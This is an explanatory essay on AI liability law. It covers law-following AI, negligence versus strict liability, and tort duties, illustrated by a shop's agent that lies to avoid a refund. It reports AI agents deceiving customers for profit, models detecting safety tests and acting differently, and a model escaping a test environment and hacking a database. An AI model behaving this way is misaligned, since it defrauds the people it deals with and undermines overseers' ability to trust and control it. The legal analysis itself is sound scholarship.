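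The shop's messages and bank records would show whether the agent's statement was false. The order of events determines whether the customer gave anything up because of that statement. If the customer posted the item before hearing from the agent, the shop didn't obtain it through the lie and may simply owe a debt.

The agent's state of mind is the hardest part. Most serious crimes require *mens rea*, a guilty mind, and Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) warn in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* that such concepts may not suit AI systems. The as-if-human wording doesn't solve this problem, because it doesn't specify what the imaginary human was thinking. There was no fraud if that human believed the refund would go out, but if a court assumes dishonesty, a payment that fails because of a bank error becomes theft.

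Courts can't observe human minds either, so they infer intent from what people do, and they could do the same with an agent. If it promised refunds to 300 customers and paid only those who complained twice, a bank error would be a poor explanation. Investigators could also run the same agent again under slightly different conditions, which they can't do with a human suspect. If it pays promptly when refunds don't affect the month's profit and stalls when they do, the profit target probably explains the lie.

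A model's written reasoning is less reliable evidence. The Claude model that kept a refund because "every dollar matters" seems to have done so deliberately. But Qwen 3.8 considered its unsolicited invoices legitimate, and a human who sincerely believed that might have a defence to fraud. If courts relied heavily on written reasoning, a developer would benefit from a model that gave innocent explanations for whatever it did.

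Civil law avoids some of this difficulty. If the shop owes a refund and doesn't pay, it is in breach of contract, whatever anyone intended, and many consumer protection laws ban misleading statements without requiring proof of intent to deceive. The legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan applies the same test to negligence, asking whether the AI's conduct would have been careless in a human. A test based on civil wrongs as well as crimes would therefore cover the refund lie more reliably than one based on theft alone. It would also cover many trivial failings, so a legislature would have to decide which ones deserve a penalty beyond ordinary compensation.

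### Law-following AI

SB 53 and the RAISE Act use the criminal law to identify disasters that developers should plan for. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Tay and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the criminal law guide AI agents' own decisions. At least in high-stakes settings such as government, agents should refuse to do anything seriously illegal, even when the people they work for demand it.

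People who give illegal orders usually need other people to carry them out, and some of those people refuse or go to the police. An AI agent that did whatever its user wanted would remove this obstacle, whether the user was a dishonest shopkeeper or a head of government. A law-following agent would still be loyal to its user, but only within the law, as a good employee is.

Earlier scholars mostly imagined programmers translating a few statutes into computer code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, because language models can read statutes and reason about them in ordinary language. An agent could therefore follow a body of law about as broad as the one that governs people, starting with core parts of criminal and constitutional law.

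O'Keefe and colleagues would place legal duties directly on AI agents. Kolt and colleagues explain that this may require the law to treat AI systems as legal actors, somewhat like corporations, which it doesn't do today. The alternative is to leave the law as it is and train agents to behave as if it applied to them. Such an agent wouldn't make fraudulent claims when marketing a product, even if the fraud statute didn't cover software. The choice makes little difference to the customer in the shop's case, so long as the training works.

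Kolt and colleagues place this idea within a wider research programme they call *legal alignment*. Besides using legal rules to decide how AI systems should act, they want to borrow lawyers' methods of interpreting rules and use legal concepts as models for building trustworthy systems. Their main reason is legitimacy. Developers now write most of the principles that shape a model's behaviour, often with little public input, whereas democratic law comes from institutions that answer to the public.

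If the shop's agent read the three-day refund rule literally, it could avoid paying refunds by never admitting that one was due. An agent that considered the rule's purpose would see that this defeats it. But human judges disagree about how far to look beyond the text, so someone would have to choose a method of interpretation for the agent.

Someone would also have to choose which law the agent follows. If the shop is in Ohio, the customer is in France and the agent runs on a server in Ireland, three sets of consumer rules might apply. Kolt and colleagues suggest giving agents up-to-date databases of local law and instructions for working out which law applies, then testing whether they get it right. They leave open whether legislators, courts, developers or users should have the final say.

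Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, goes further in making law the starting point for alignment. Boeglin complains that earlier writers treated law as an umpire that calls fouls, and neglected its use as a coach. The article's main example is a user who asks ChatGPT to book the best hotel in Speedway, Indiana, for a date that turns out to be the day of the Indianapolis 500 motor race. Rooms cost $1,000, and there are equally good and much cheaper hotels in neighbouring Indianapolis. Boeglin divides the agent's problem into four parts, and finds legal guidance for each:

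- *Control*: the agent needs authority for what it does. The law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, already says when someone has it.
- *Orientation*: the agent must know whom it serves. It should be loyal to the user, and not choose a worse room because the developer earns a higher commission.
- *Divination*: the agent has to work out what the user wants from a short instruction. Contract law has long experience of filling gaps with custom, past dealings and what is reasonable.
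- *Ethics*: some methods are forbidden even if the user wouldn't mind them. The agent may not blackmail the hotelier or hack the booking system to get a lower price.

In the shop, loyalty to the owner would not protect the customer, and might leave the customer worse off. The customer's protection has to come from the limits that Boeglin classes as ethics, which apply to anyone who acts for someone else.

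Boeglin also argues that law is well suited to machines because statutes and court decisions are written down, so a model can learn from them. This is true, but the business trials suggest that learning a norm is easier than acting on it, and developers still need reasons to train models to act on norms. Kolt and colleagues distinguish their programme from regulating companies but want both, and they worry that few institutions yet support designing AI to follow the law.

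### Shared law or shared values?

In an early and more radical proposal, Robin Hanson argued in 2009 that whether AI systems obey the law matters more than what they want. He compared choosing future robots to choosing a country to live in. Someone forced to emigrate would look for friends, low prices, well-paid work and protection from theft. They would not pick a country because its people were weak and stupid, or because they gave the right answers in a survey of values.

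If robots were about as capable as people, they would be like good immigrants, and people could trade with them as long as they obeyed the law. If robots became far more capable, humanity would be like the pensioners mentioned earlier and would mainly need the robots to respect its property.

An obvious reply is that engineers who can make a robot respect the law could presumably give it other values too. Katja Grace, who writes about the future of AI, agreed that doing so would be better in principle. People gain a lot from trading with the rest of the world, but they would gain much more if the rest of the world wanted to please them. But Grace came to think that law would matter more in practice, because most people will not build the AI systems they deal with and can't see what those systems value.

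It is much easier to check whether someone follows a rule than whether they strike the best possible balance among everyone's values. An inspector may struggle to find out whether a company gives its workers proper toilet breaks, but it is practically impossible to find out whether the company's policy on breaks strikes that balance. This may be the best argument for the as-if-human test, and it applies to both ordinary companies and AI agents.

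Grace at first doubted that law could restrain AI systems much more powerful than people, but became somewhat more optimistic. On this account, law works because a large group commits itself to defending whoever is under attack. Anyone who wants to rob a minority has to persuade a majority to join in, and risks punishment if the plan leaks. Potential allies also have to worry that they could be robbed next. Because this doesn't depend on kindness, it might work even among machines that lack it.

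The argument partly answers Sotala and Yampolskiy's objection that only AI systems with acceptable values could enforce the law against powerful AI, because the enforcers might only need to fear what would happen if law broke down. But Grace's account depends on no single AI system being stronger than all the others combined, and on there being no sharp division between humans and machines that would make humans an obvious group to exclude. To avoid such a division, Grace warned against separate legal systems for the two, which favours judging AI conduct by human law.

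A world with many copies of a few models may not meet these conditions. A human conspirator has to approach others one at a time and risk betrayal, but a million copies of the same model might all reach the same decision without communicating. Grace's argument is therefore more reassuring if many developers build different AI systems.

### What obedience to the law leaves out

An agent can treat people badly without breaking the law. The shop's agent might answer each refund request with one more polite question until most customers gave up, or recommend an expensive warranty to anyone who seemed confused. Some of this would violate consumer law in some places, but much of it wouldn't. Conscience and the fear of a bad reputation often keep people from treating others badly in ways the law allows, but an agent that cared only about the law would have neither.

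Kolt and colleagues accept this point and call legal alignment a "lower bound", to be used alongside other methods. Boeglin also expects critics to say that law is flawed, incomplete, burdensome and designed for humans. Incompleteness is a serious objection to using law as an AI system's only guide, but a much weaker one to using it as a minimum, since the shop's customer would clearly be better off with an agent that at least refused to defraud people.

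Unjust law is a bigger problem. In a country that bans criticism of the government, a law-following agent might help the police find critics. Kolt and colleagues refer to rules made through legitimate processes in democratic societies, which excludes the worst cases. But someone must decide which governments and laws are legitimate, and people disagree about that just as they disagree about values.

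The powerful can also change the law. A government that wants to persecute a minority needs officials to cooperate, and some may resign, leak documents or work slowly. If the government replaced them with law-following agents, it might only have to pass a statute. The proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues offers some protection because it gives a central place to constitutional law, which is usually harder to change than a statute. That helps only where the constitution protects the minority and courts are still willing to enforce it.

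Finally, an agent may obey the law only when obeying is more profitable than breaking it. Suppose keeping the refund saves the shop $80, but if the customer disputes the charge, the shop has to return the money and pay a $120 penalty, for a total of $200. If 30% of customers dispute the charge, lying costs the shop $60 on average, so an agent that cares only about profit will lie. If enforcement becomes more likely and 50% dispute it, lying costs $100 on average, so the same agent will pay the refund even though the law hasn't changed.

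A developer therefore can't make an agent reliably obey the law just by teaching it to calculate penalties. The agent has to refuse to commit fraud even when nobody is likely to notice, and training it to do that is close to training it to be honest. The law gives the developer a more precise target, but it helps much less in checking whether the agent meets it, because, as Kolt and colleagues note, models sometimes detect when they are being tested for safety. An agent that pays every refund in a test might still withhold one from a customer who seems unlikely to complain.

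## Which liability rule gives developers the best reason to build safer systems?

The shop's agent keeps the refund because someone else bears the loss. Its developer may be in a similar position. If other people bear the harm a model does, the developer can save money by leaving the model as it is. Economists call this kind of harm a *negative externality*, and they usually propose making whoever causes it pay. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) argues that this externality is the core problem with frontier AI and that liability addresses it directly.

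A tax could in principle give developers the same incentive. Taxes suit greenhouse gases because governments can measure emissions and estimate the damage per ton, whereas nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station. Weil thinks the reverse is true of AI. Nobody can say how much danger each training decision adds, but once harm has happened, people can often trace it to one system and the companies behind it.

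Even without liability, customers harmed by a model can complain or buy from a competitor, though they may not notice the harm and may find it hard to switch. People who have no dealings with the developer can't do either, so companies will tend to spend too little on protecting them, as Weil (2025) points out in *The Case for AI Liability*. In the shop's case, the developer's customer is the owner, who gains $80 from the lie and may never hear of it. The person who loses the $80 didn't choose the model, so competition might even favour a slightly dishonest agent over an honest one.

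### The Hand formula

Negligence turns on reasonable care, and the best-known definition of that comes from the American judge Learned Hand, who in 1947 decided a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor while nobody was aboard. Hand compared the burden of a precaution, *B*, with the probability of an accident, *p*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*. Leaving the precaution out is negligent if

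*B* < *pL*.

A precaution rarely eliminates a danger, so economists take *pL* to mean the expected harm that the precaution would prevent. Juries seldom do this calculation, but it shows what an ideal negligence rule would require.

Suppose a developer has built an AI agent that runs factories. There is a 1% chance that the agent will skip fire checks at many sites to keep production up, causing fires that do $10 billion of harm to the neighbours. The expected harm is therefore $100 million. Extra training and testing would cost $40 million and cut the chance to 0.2%, reducing the expected harm to $20 million. The precaution prevents $80 million of expected harm for $40 million, so a developer that omits it is negligent.

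Strict liability leads to the same precaution, because spending $40 million saves the developer $80 million in expected damages. The difference is that a careful developer must pay for the remaining $20 million in expected harm under strict liability but not under negligence.

Suppose the release would earn the developer $15 million after paying for the precaution. Under negligence the developer would release the agent, but under strict liability it would expect to lose $5 million, so it would keep the agent off the market. If nobody else gains or loses, strict liability gives the right result, since the release would do $20 million of expected harm for $15 million of profit.

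But suppose the agent also makes the factories cleaner, and the better air is worth $30 million to people who pay nothing for it. The release now has a net value of $25 million ($15 million plus $30 million, minus $20 million). The developer still expects to lose $5 million under strict liability, so the rule blocks a release that would do more good than harm.

| | No liability | Negligence | Strict liability |
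|---|---|---|---|
| Does the developer take the precaution? | No | Yes | Only if it releases the agent |
| Does it release the agent? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Developer's expected profit | $55 million | $15 million | $0 |
| Net value to society, without the cleaner air | −$45 million | −$5 million | $0 |
| Net value to society, with the cleaner air | −$15 million | $25 million | $0 |

If we leave out the cleaner air, either rule is far better than no liability. The choice between them depends on benefits that the developer can't charge for. But the example assumes that the company could pay $10 billion, that every victim sues, and that the court gets the numbers right.

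### Deciding whether to release at all

Economists distinguish how carefully someone does a thing from how much of it they do, which they call the *activity level*. A standard argument for strict liability is that negligence controls only care. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the example of a driver who runs someone over in an SUV. The court will consider whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the driver needed such a large vehicle or whether the trip was worth the risk to other people.

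Weil expects courts to treat AI developers the same way. A court would check whether the company had used established safety techniques, but not whether it was reasonable to build such a system when nobody knows how to make it reliably safe. If so, the factory developer can release its agent after spending the $40 million, even if the agent is worth very little.

Ramakrishnan gives the fullest reply in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Ramakrishnan grants that a truck driver who takes a much longer route for the view won't be found negligent for choosing that route. But people accept driving and its risks as a normal part of life, and they don't similarly accept the release of an AI system whose dangers its maker can't predict or prevent. The distinction between too much activity and too little care is also fairly arbitrary, since a reckless release can be described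 as either. Courts have sometimes held that doing something at all is negligent, such as selling a drug too harmful for anyone to take.

If Ramakrishnan is right, negligence can give the right result in both versions of the factory example. A court would find the release negligent when its only benefit is $15 million of profit, and accept it when it also brings cleaner air worth $30 million. In theory, this makes negligence better than strict liability. But the court would have to estimate the remaining risk, the developer's profit and the value of the cleaner air, while under strict liability it only has to establish who caused the fires and how much damage they did.

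There is little evidence yet on how courts will rule. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer defended a model's dangerously misaligned behaviour by saying it was impossible to predict or prevent. The developers all argued instead that they had taken reasonable precautions. This suggests that the companies' lawyers consider the first defence weak, but it doesn't address Weil's worry that the second will succeed.

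Weil makes another, seemingly stronger argument about precautions that nobody has invented yet. Suppose $6 million of research would produce a new training method that cuts the chance of the fires from 0.2% to 0.05%, and so reduces the remaining expected harm from $20 million to $5 million. Under strict liability, the developer has a good reason to do the research because it turns an expected loss of $5 million into a profit of $4 million. Under negligence, the developer gains almost nothing, because no claimant can blame it for omitting a method that doesn't exist. This is a serious advantage for strict liability in a field where the known methods are not good enough.

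This advantage is smaller than it looks from the numbers, because other companies can often copy a safety discovery without paying for it. Weil accepts that developers would still do too little alignment research under strict liability, and proposes prizes and other public funding to make up the difference.

### Benefits the developer can't charge for

The $30 million of cleaner air illustrates Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability, which is that companies must pay for all the harm they cause but collect only part of the benefit they create. The uncollected share is likely to be large for general-purpose models because people use them for so many tasks.

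Weil answers that strict liability slows AI development only when the expected damages approach the benefits, because developers and their customers would be willing to pay for smaller damages. This is true in the version of the example without the cleaner air, but not in the version with it, because the people who breathe the air aren't customers. For such cases Weil recommends subsidies. If a government paid the factory developer more than $5 million, the release would be profitable again, and the developer would still bear the cost of the fires.

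Ramakrishnan replies that a subsidy of this kind might persuade a developer to release a model it would otherwise withhold, but would not change how the model handles individual requests. Suppose a programmer asks a model for a piece of security code. Answering earns the developer $1 and is worth $50 to the programmer and others. There is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the programmer is a criminal who will use the code to do $100,000 of damage, so the expected harm is $10. Society gains $41 from the answer, but a developer that is strictly liable for misuse loses $9 by giving it, and will train the model to refuse. A billion-dollar grant for AI research would not change that loss. The government would have to pay at least $9 for each such answer, and then work out the right payment for medical advice, legal advice and everything else. Ramakrishnan thinks no legislature is likely to set up such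 a scheme, and doubts that officials could run it well.

Negligence has a milder version of the same problem. Courts make mistakes, and lawsuits are expensive even for defendants that win, so a cautious developer may still refuse too often. Judges can reduce this effect by dismissing weak claims early.

One compromise is to keep strict liability for a few extreme dangers. Weil would add frontier AI development to the abnormally dangerous activities that already carry strict liability. Others would apply it only to harm from abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan doubts that a court could draw the boundary. A model that can attack a power grid by itself seems abnormally dangerous, but it is less clear whether a model that finds security holes in complex software is, or one that finds them only in simple software. These abilities differ mainly in how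 much risk they create, and courts already weigh risk under negligence. Once many models have a dangerous ability, releasing another might also help defenders more than attackers.

Most of these examples involve misuse, however, and strict liability looks better when the system itself behaves badly. Nobody benefits when an agent lies about refunds or skips fire checks, so a developer that goes too far in suppressing such conduct does little harm. Ramakrishnan largely agrees, and is open to a form of strict liability limited to egregious malfunctions. Outrageous behavior by a model is strong evidence that its developer was careless, so the two rules would usually give the same answer. The two scholars are therefore closer on systems that lack human values than their titles suggest. They still differ over releases like the factory agent, a useful system that could go badly wrong even after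 its developer has taken every sensible precaution.

Even a rule limited to malfunctions could discourage safety measures, depending on how the law defines a malfunction. Under a leading American definition, a product malfunctions when it departs from what its maker evidently intended. Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, notes that developers often write safety measures as goals, such as "do not crash". Every crash then counts as a malfunction, so a company that adds the goal takes on liability for every failure to meet it. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax" on safety measures, and proposes instead to judge the product by whether it was more dangerous than consumers would expect after an adequate warning. This test would probably work for a car's passengers, but it would be harder to apply to the factories' neighbours, who never saw a warning.

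### What courts and developers know

Under strict liability, the claimant does not have to prove fault. *The Law and Economics of AI Liability* (Buiten, de Streel and Peitz, 2022) describes a halfway option in European law, in which the court presumes fault unless the defendant disproves it.

In the factory example, proving fault means showing that a $40 million precaution would have prevented $80 million of expected harm. The company holds most of the evidence for both figures. Suppose the court wrongly concludes that the precaution would have lowered the chance of the fires by 0.3 percentage points instead of 0.8. It will then calculate that the precaution would have prevented only $30 million of expected harm, and find that the company acted reasonably in leaving it out. A developer that expects this mistake will skip the precaution and save $40 million. Under strict liability the court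 needs neither figure, which is why Weil considers the rule easier to apply. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) notes the related arguments that strict liability makes the law more predictable and reduces litigation.

Strict liability leaves the calculation to the developer, who usually knows the most about the model. Lawmakers don't first have to agree on how dangerous AI is, which Weil considers a major advantage while experts disagree so widely. But this makes the developer's own estimate critical. If an overconfident company puts the chance of the fires at 0.1% instead of 1%, it expects only $10 million of harm and skips the precaution under either rule, unless it fears that a court will judge the risk more accurately. Weil would address overconfidence by requiring insurance, so that an insurer also has to estimate the risk.

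Strict liability is also often weaker in practice than in the example. Buiten and colleagues note that legislatures usually pair it with limits on the kinds or amount of damages a victim can claim. If a statute capped damages at $6 billion, the factory developer's remaining cost would fall from $20 million to $12 million. The developer would then release the agent to earn $15 million in profit, even in the version of the example where the release does more harm than good.

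One advantage of negligence over strict liability is that it gives claimants more reason to investigate a company's conduct. To prove fault, they have to find out which tests the company skipped and which warnings it ignored. Journalists and regulators can then use what they find. Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that damage to a company's reputation deters it more than the money it loses in court.

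Ramakrishnan still doesn't think this justifies making the victim of an obvious malfunction prove fault, because it is unfair to make injured people investigate companies for everyone else's benefit. Many would investigate anyway, since evidence of bad conduct can win them punitive damages. Early chatbot lawsuits give this some support, as the families suing OpenAI have made detailed allegations about rushed safety testing.

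### A formal model of AI liability

The factory example treats the agent's design as fixed, apart from one precaution, but a developer also chooses how much to let the system do without a human. In *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, the economists Chen and Hua (2024) model this choice mathematically for partly autonomous products such as self-driving cars.

The model rests on three main assumptions:

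- Both the human user and the AI can cause failures that harm third parties.
- The AI may also create an extreme risk, meaning harm on such a scale that making the company pay for all of it is impractical.
- The product's level of autonomy and the research spent on making it safer both respond to the liability rule.

The first result is that making companies pay more than the actual loss in ordinary accidents can reduce excessive autonomy in AI systems and leave society better off, even if it also reduces research. A plausible explanation is that greater autonomy brings both ordinary accidents and a risk of catastrophe, and the company would never fully pay for a catastrophe. The extra charge on accidents partly makes up for that shortfall.

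If research reduces the AI's risks generally, a well-designed liability rule can produce both the right level of autonomy and the right amount of research. If the research targets only the extreme risk, no liability rule can achieve full efficiency, and Chen and Hua find that regulation limiting the risk can do better. For example, a company that pays $1.50 for every dollar of ordinary harm has a strong reason to prevent small accidents, but a discovery that prevents only catastrophes would not reduce its payments.

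This complicates the choice between negligence and strict liability, because even full strict liability, with damages equal to the harm, can be too weak. It also gives some mathematical support for regulating the worst dangers. However, the results are based on assumptions about how companies respond, not on observations of real companies. Formal models also disagree. Langlais and Li studied a monopolist developing robots that people can either drive themselves or leave to run alone, and found that the ranking of liability rules by their effect on output and autonomy depends on the size of the market.

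Two other proposals concern the losses that remain even when everyone has taken care, like the $20 million in the factory example. *Liability for Robots* would make the manufacturer bear this residual liability. Its formal model suggests that this rule can simultaneously encourage careful use, sensible activity levels, safety research and the adoption of safer technology. Logue (2026), in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, would make the developer's liability depend on what the remaining risk is, who can reduce it and who can insure it. The developer of an AI financial adviser would not be liable for losses in a market crash, because a crash hits all the adviser's clients together and the developer can neither prevent it nor insure against it. Logue's approach also seems sensible for misaligned behaviour, because the developer controls the training that can reduce an agent's willingness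 to skip fire checks.

### Reasons not to investigate

All these arguments assume that developers try to learn how dangerous their systems are. Ramakrishnan warns that liability gives them a reason not to. Companies already have commercial reasons to avoid bad news about their products. An internal study that finds a danger can also help a claimant prove that the product caused the injury and show that the company knew about the danger, which may lead to punitive damages.

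Suppose the factory developer suspects a second problem with its agent. A $2 million study would let the company fix enough of the problem to save $5 million in expected damages. But the study would also leave a written record, which would add $4 million to what the company expects to pay for the accidents that still happen. The company would therefore lose $1 million by doing the study, even though the study would prevent $5 million of harm.

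A company can also use its studies to show that it took care, but the history of toxic chemicals suggests that companies often expect their studies to hurt them. Regulators can at least demand tests or information from chemical and car makers. AI developers in the United States face much less of this oversight, even under laws such as California's SB 53.

Switching to strict liability would help in one respect, because evidence that the company knew about a danger matters less when a claimant doesn't have to prove fault. That evidence would still matter a lot, since punitive damages depend on bad conduct and juries tend to award more for pain and suffering when a company has behaved badly. A legislature could abolish both kinds of award, but this would weaken deterrence generally.

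In another respect, strict liability makes the problem worse. Once fault is irrelevant, a claimant mainly has to show that the product caused the harm, so evidence of causation becomes more dangerous to the company. Ramakrishnan illustrates this with the choice of how to release a model. A developer can keep the model on its own servers, where it can log how people use it, or publish the model's *weights*, the numbers that make it work, so that anyone can run a copy. If a criminal uses a published copy in a cyberattack, the victims will struggle to prove which model was involved. The developer therefore has a reason to prefer publication even when it is the riskier choice. Negligence gives the developer a reason against publishing that strict liability does not, because a court may find that publishing the weights was careless.

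So neither rule solves the problem, and Ramakrishnan thinks any duty to pay compensation will cause it to some degree. The problem is especially worrying for AI because developers have most of the expertise, and the public depends on them to discover dangers that nobody yet understands well. The argument is about incentives, and it doesn't show how much research companies have avoided. Ramakrishnan also allows that frontier developers are not driven purely by self-interest, but sees no reason to assume they are much more selfless than other manufacturers of dangerous products.

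Legislatures could give developers a financial reason to look for risks. Ramakrishnan suggests that a developer that loses a lawsuit should pay extra damages if it failed to look for the harm and disclose it, or did not hire independent experts to investigate that kind of risk. After a catastrophe, directors and officers might have to pay personally if the company had not hired such experts, or if it had left out a safety measure that a comparable developer used and that would probably have prevented the disaster.

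In the factory example, an extra penalty for failing to investigate would make the study worthwhile if it added more than $1 million to the company's expected costs. But the penalty applies only if someone is harmed, sues and wins, and a company that never investigated leaves less evidence to support their case. Ramakrishnan doubts that such penalties would be enough, and wants the law to require developers to investigate their systems and let independent experts or officials check the work before anyone is hurt. This is a change from a September 2024 newspaper article, in which Ramakrishnan argued for building on tort law because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged and detailed regulation might be premature. The 2026 article says that those capabilities are now emerging.

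## What must a victim prove when an AI system behaves badly?

Suppose the online shop goes out of business before the customer gets the $80 back. The contract claim is now worthless, so the customer considers suing the developer. American law has a tort called *deceit* for lies that cost people money, but it applies only to defendants who lied knowingly. Neither the shop's owner nor the developer did, and nobody can sue the agent. The remaining option is negligence, where the customer must prove duty, breach, causation and loss, and would probably fail to prove duty.

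### Losses that developers have no duty to prevent

People owe strangers a duty of reasonable care, but that duty rarely covers purely financial losses. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), accountants carelessly audited a client, and a lender who trusted their report lost money on a loan to that client. New York's highest court rejected the lender's negligence claim because the accountants had no special relationship with the lender. A contract would have created one, and an invitation to rely on the report might have too.

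The usual reason for this rule is that purely financial losses can spread without limit, unlike the damage from a car crash. For example, a careless audit can mislead everyone who reads it.

Ramakrishnan argues that the rule would also defeat a claim by a customer whom an AI agent had defrauded. In Ramakrishnan's analogy, a famous stock trader's trained parrot escapes and starts making plausible remarks about the market. If somebody buys shares on the parrot's advice and loses money, the trader owes them nothing, even if the loss was foreseeable. Almost everyone would see a difference between the parrot and an AI agent that cheats people, but the existing rule treats the parrot's owner and the agent's developer alike.

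The result would change if the agent's lie had led to property damage. Suppose the faulty item was a heater, and the agent avoided a refund by telling the customer it was safe to use. If the heater then burned down the kitchen, the ordinary duty of care would normally apply, even if the developer's training and the agent's motive were the same as before.

Negligence law leaves a similar gap for emotional harm. Suppose a chatbot has sexual conversations with a child, who suffers severe distress but no physical injury. Courts allow negligence claims for distress only in narrow situations, such as when someone sees a close relative killed or when an undertaker mishandles a body. Selling someone a product rarely qualifies. In 2011 a New Jersey court held that a restaurant owed no duty of care to vegetarians who were distressed after it served them meat.

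Ramakrishnan's third example is a "detention bot" that locks a shop's doors when it detects a possible theft. If the bot traps an innocent shopper because its developer barely tested it, the shopper may have no claim against the developer. Most courts protect people from wrongful detention only when somebody detains them intentionally, although a few have considered a wider duty.

### Proving breach, causation and loss

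If a court did recognise a duty to the shop's customer, the customer would next have to show that the developer had been careless. A reasonable developer might, for example, have tested how the agent handled refunds that would make it miss a profit target. The developer would struggle to argue that the danger was unforeseeable, since researchers have repeatedly caught frontier models deceiving people in tests.

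Finding an expert to explain this to a jury may be harder. Many people who understand frontier models work for the developers, or used to and may still own shares. Independent testing groups often depend on the same companies for access to their models. Ramakrishnan therefore expects some claimants to struggle even when they have all the documents they need.

To prove causation, the customer must show that the developer's carelessness led to the lie and that the lie led to the loss. The developer may reply that even thorough tests would have missed the lie. If the customer believed the agent and therefore let the bank's deadline for disputing the charge pass, the lie cost the customer $80. If the customer never had a way to dispute the charge, the money was lost because the shop didn't pay its debt, and the lie may have made no difference.

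Judges sometimes require less proof of causation when a defendant has behaved very badly. In a 1962 case, a sailor fell overboard and the ship's captain decided against a search, over five hours after the last sighting of the man. No one could show that a search would have saved him, but the appeals court ordered the shipping company to pay full damages. Courts might be equally lenient with a claimant who has evidence that a developer ignored warnings of fraud.

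Finally, it isn't worth hiring a lawyer to recover $80. A class action might solve this. If the same model had cheated 50,000 customers of different shops out of $80 each, their combined claim would be $4 million, provided a court agreed their cases were similar enough to hear together.

### Is an AI model a product?

If a model counts as a product, a claimant may be able to use products liability as well as negligence. One test for products liability is whether the product was as safe as consumers would expect, and consumers don't expect a refund agent to lie. But products liability usually covers only injury and property damage, so it might not cover the $80.

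Courts have begun to decide whether software counts as a product, but they disagree. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal trial judge in Florida held that a chatbot built on a language model was a product. A Missouri appeals court said the same of Lyft's ride-hailing app. In 2023, a California state judge held that social media platforms were not products but let negligence claims against them continue. That same year, a federal judge in California decided that some features of these platforms could be products.

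Even a uniform answer would leave gaps, because products liability applies only to products sold or distributed commercially. It wouldn't cover a model stolen from a careless developer or one that a developer uses only internally, and it probably wouldn't cover a model whose weights a developer gives away for no commercial reason. In July 2026, an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and hacked another company's database. Nobody had sold the victim anything, so negligence would be the more natural claim.

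Ramakrishnan also worries about how juries would approach these cases. Under California's standard instruction on defective design, jurors consider whether a safer alternative design was feasible and what it would have cost. These questions suit a ladder better than an AI model, because developers don't design a model's weights in the ordinary sense. Training finds the weights by trial and error, and the victim's main complaint may be that the company tested too little or failed to monitor how people used the model. Catherine Sharkey, a leading defender of products liability for AI, replies that claimants can cite choices about data and testing as part of a products claim. They can, but a negligence instruction would direct the jury to those choices more plainly.

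The focus on consumers is a more serious problem for the shop's customer. A person injured by a criminal who had turned fertiliser into a weapon sued the manufacturer. In 1998, a federal appeals court rejected the claim because the fertiliser was as safe as a farmer would expect. The shop's customer didn't buy the AI agent that cheated them, so a court that considered only the buyer's expectations might similarly overlook the customer.

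### Treating the agent as an employee

Under *vicarious liability*, a shop usually has to pay if its assistant cheats a customer at the till, however carefully it chose and supervised the assistant. Some scholars would extend this rule to AI, so that a developer or user would pay whenever an agent did something that would be a tort if a human did it. A customer cheated by an AI agent could then sue over the agent's deceit without having to prove that the developer owed a duty of care. Ramakrishnan accepts that this is a real advantage and sees no great difficulty in attributing intentions to an agent that pursues goals.

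But employers are liable only for what employees do as part of their work. Suppose a user sends an agent to buy party supplies, and along the way it defrauds a stranger in an unrelated conversation. The stranger might get nothing, because the fraud wasn't part of the agent's task. A developer that has published a model's weights is even less like an employer, because it no longer controls the copies. Ramakrishnan compares it to a charity that gives a young man job training. The charity isn't his employer when he later injures someone while working for another company.

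Vicarious liability can also direct the court's attention to the wrong conduct. Suppose a model tells someone that a poisonous mushroom is edible because its developer connected it to an unreliable database. A court would have to decide whether the model was careless to rely on the database, when the obvious question is whether the developer was careless to supply it. Or suppose a user tells one of a company's chatbots about suicidal thoughts, then asks another for dangerous information. The second chatbot may have had no reason for suspicion, but the company could have passed on what the user had told the first.

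It is also unclear what counts as reasonable care for an AI system. A court could compare a diagnostic model's error rate with that of human doctors, but if nearly all doctors come to rely on the model, the two rates will be much the same. For a general assistant that runs a house and causes a fire, there may be no sensible comparison. These objections are strong when the complaint is about carelessness, but much weaker when an agent lies to avoid paying a refund, because courts already know what deceit is.

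### A duty not to release an artificial swindler

Ramakrishnan would keep negligence but change two of its rules. The first is the duty of care, which would require developers to take reasonable care not to release agents that do things that would be an intentional tort or a crime if a comparable human did them. The shop's customer could then sue for the $80 but would still have to prove that the developer had been careless.

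A broader duty would cover too much. If developers had to avoid causing severe emotional distress of any kind, they might be liable for retiring a popular model. Some users described grief when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in 2025. If everyone had to take care not to help others commit fraud, a programming teacher could be sued whenever a former student committed it.

Ramakrishnan gives several reasons for giving developers this narrower duty. Many have promised governments to guard against such behaviour, and governments may have held back from regulating partly because of those promises. People who deal with an agent depend heavily on its developer's care. The developer also made the agent, including its tendency to cheat, whereas the programming teacher didn't make the student.

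The promises are probably the weakest of these reasons. The shop's customer never relied on them, and companies might make fewer public commitments if they expected courts to turn them into legal duties. The comparison with a negligent employer is more persuasive. In *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), New York's highest court allowed a claim against an investment bank whose employee had defrauded an outsider, because the bank allegedly knew or should have known that he was a risk. A dissenting judge objected that this was an ordinary case of financial loss. A developer whose own tests show an agent cheating customers is much like the bank, but one decision in one state is weak support for a national rule.

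The duty would be harder to apply to some of the conduct seen in trials. Suppose someone had paid one of the invoices that Qwen 3.8 sent for audits nobody had ordered. Ramakrishnan would extend the duty to victims who reasonably relied on a false statement, but is less sure about careless victims. A court might say a sensible person checks an unexpected invoice before paying it. The people most likely to pay without checking, such as the elderly or confused, could then have the weakest claims.

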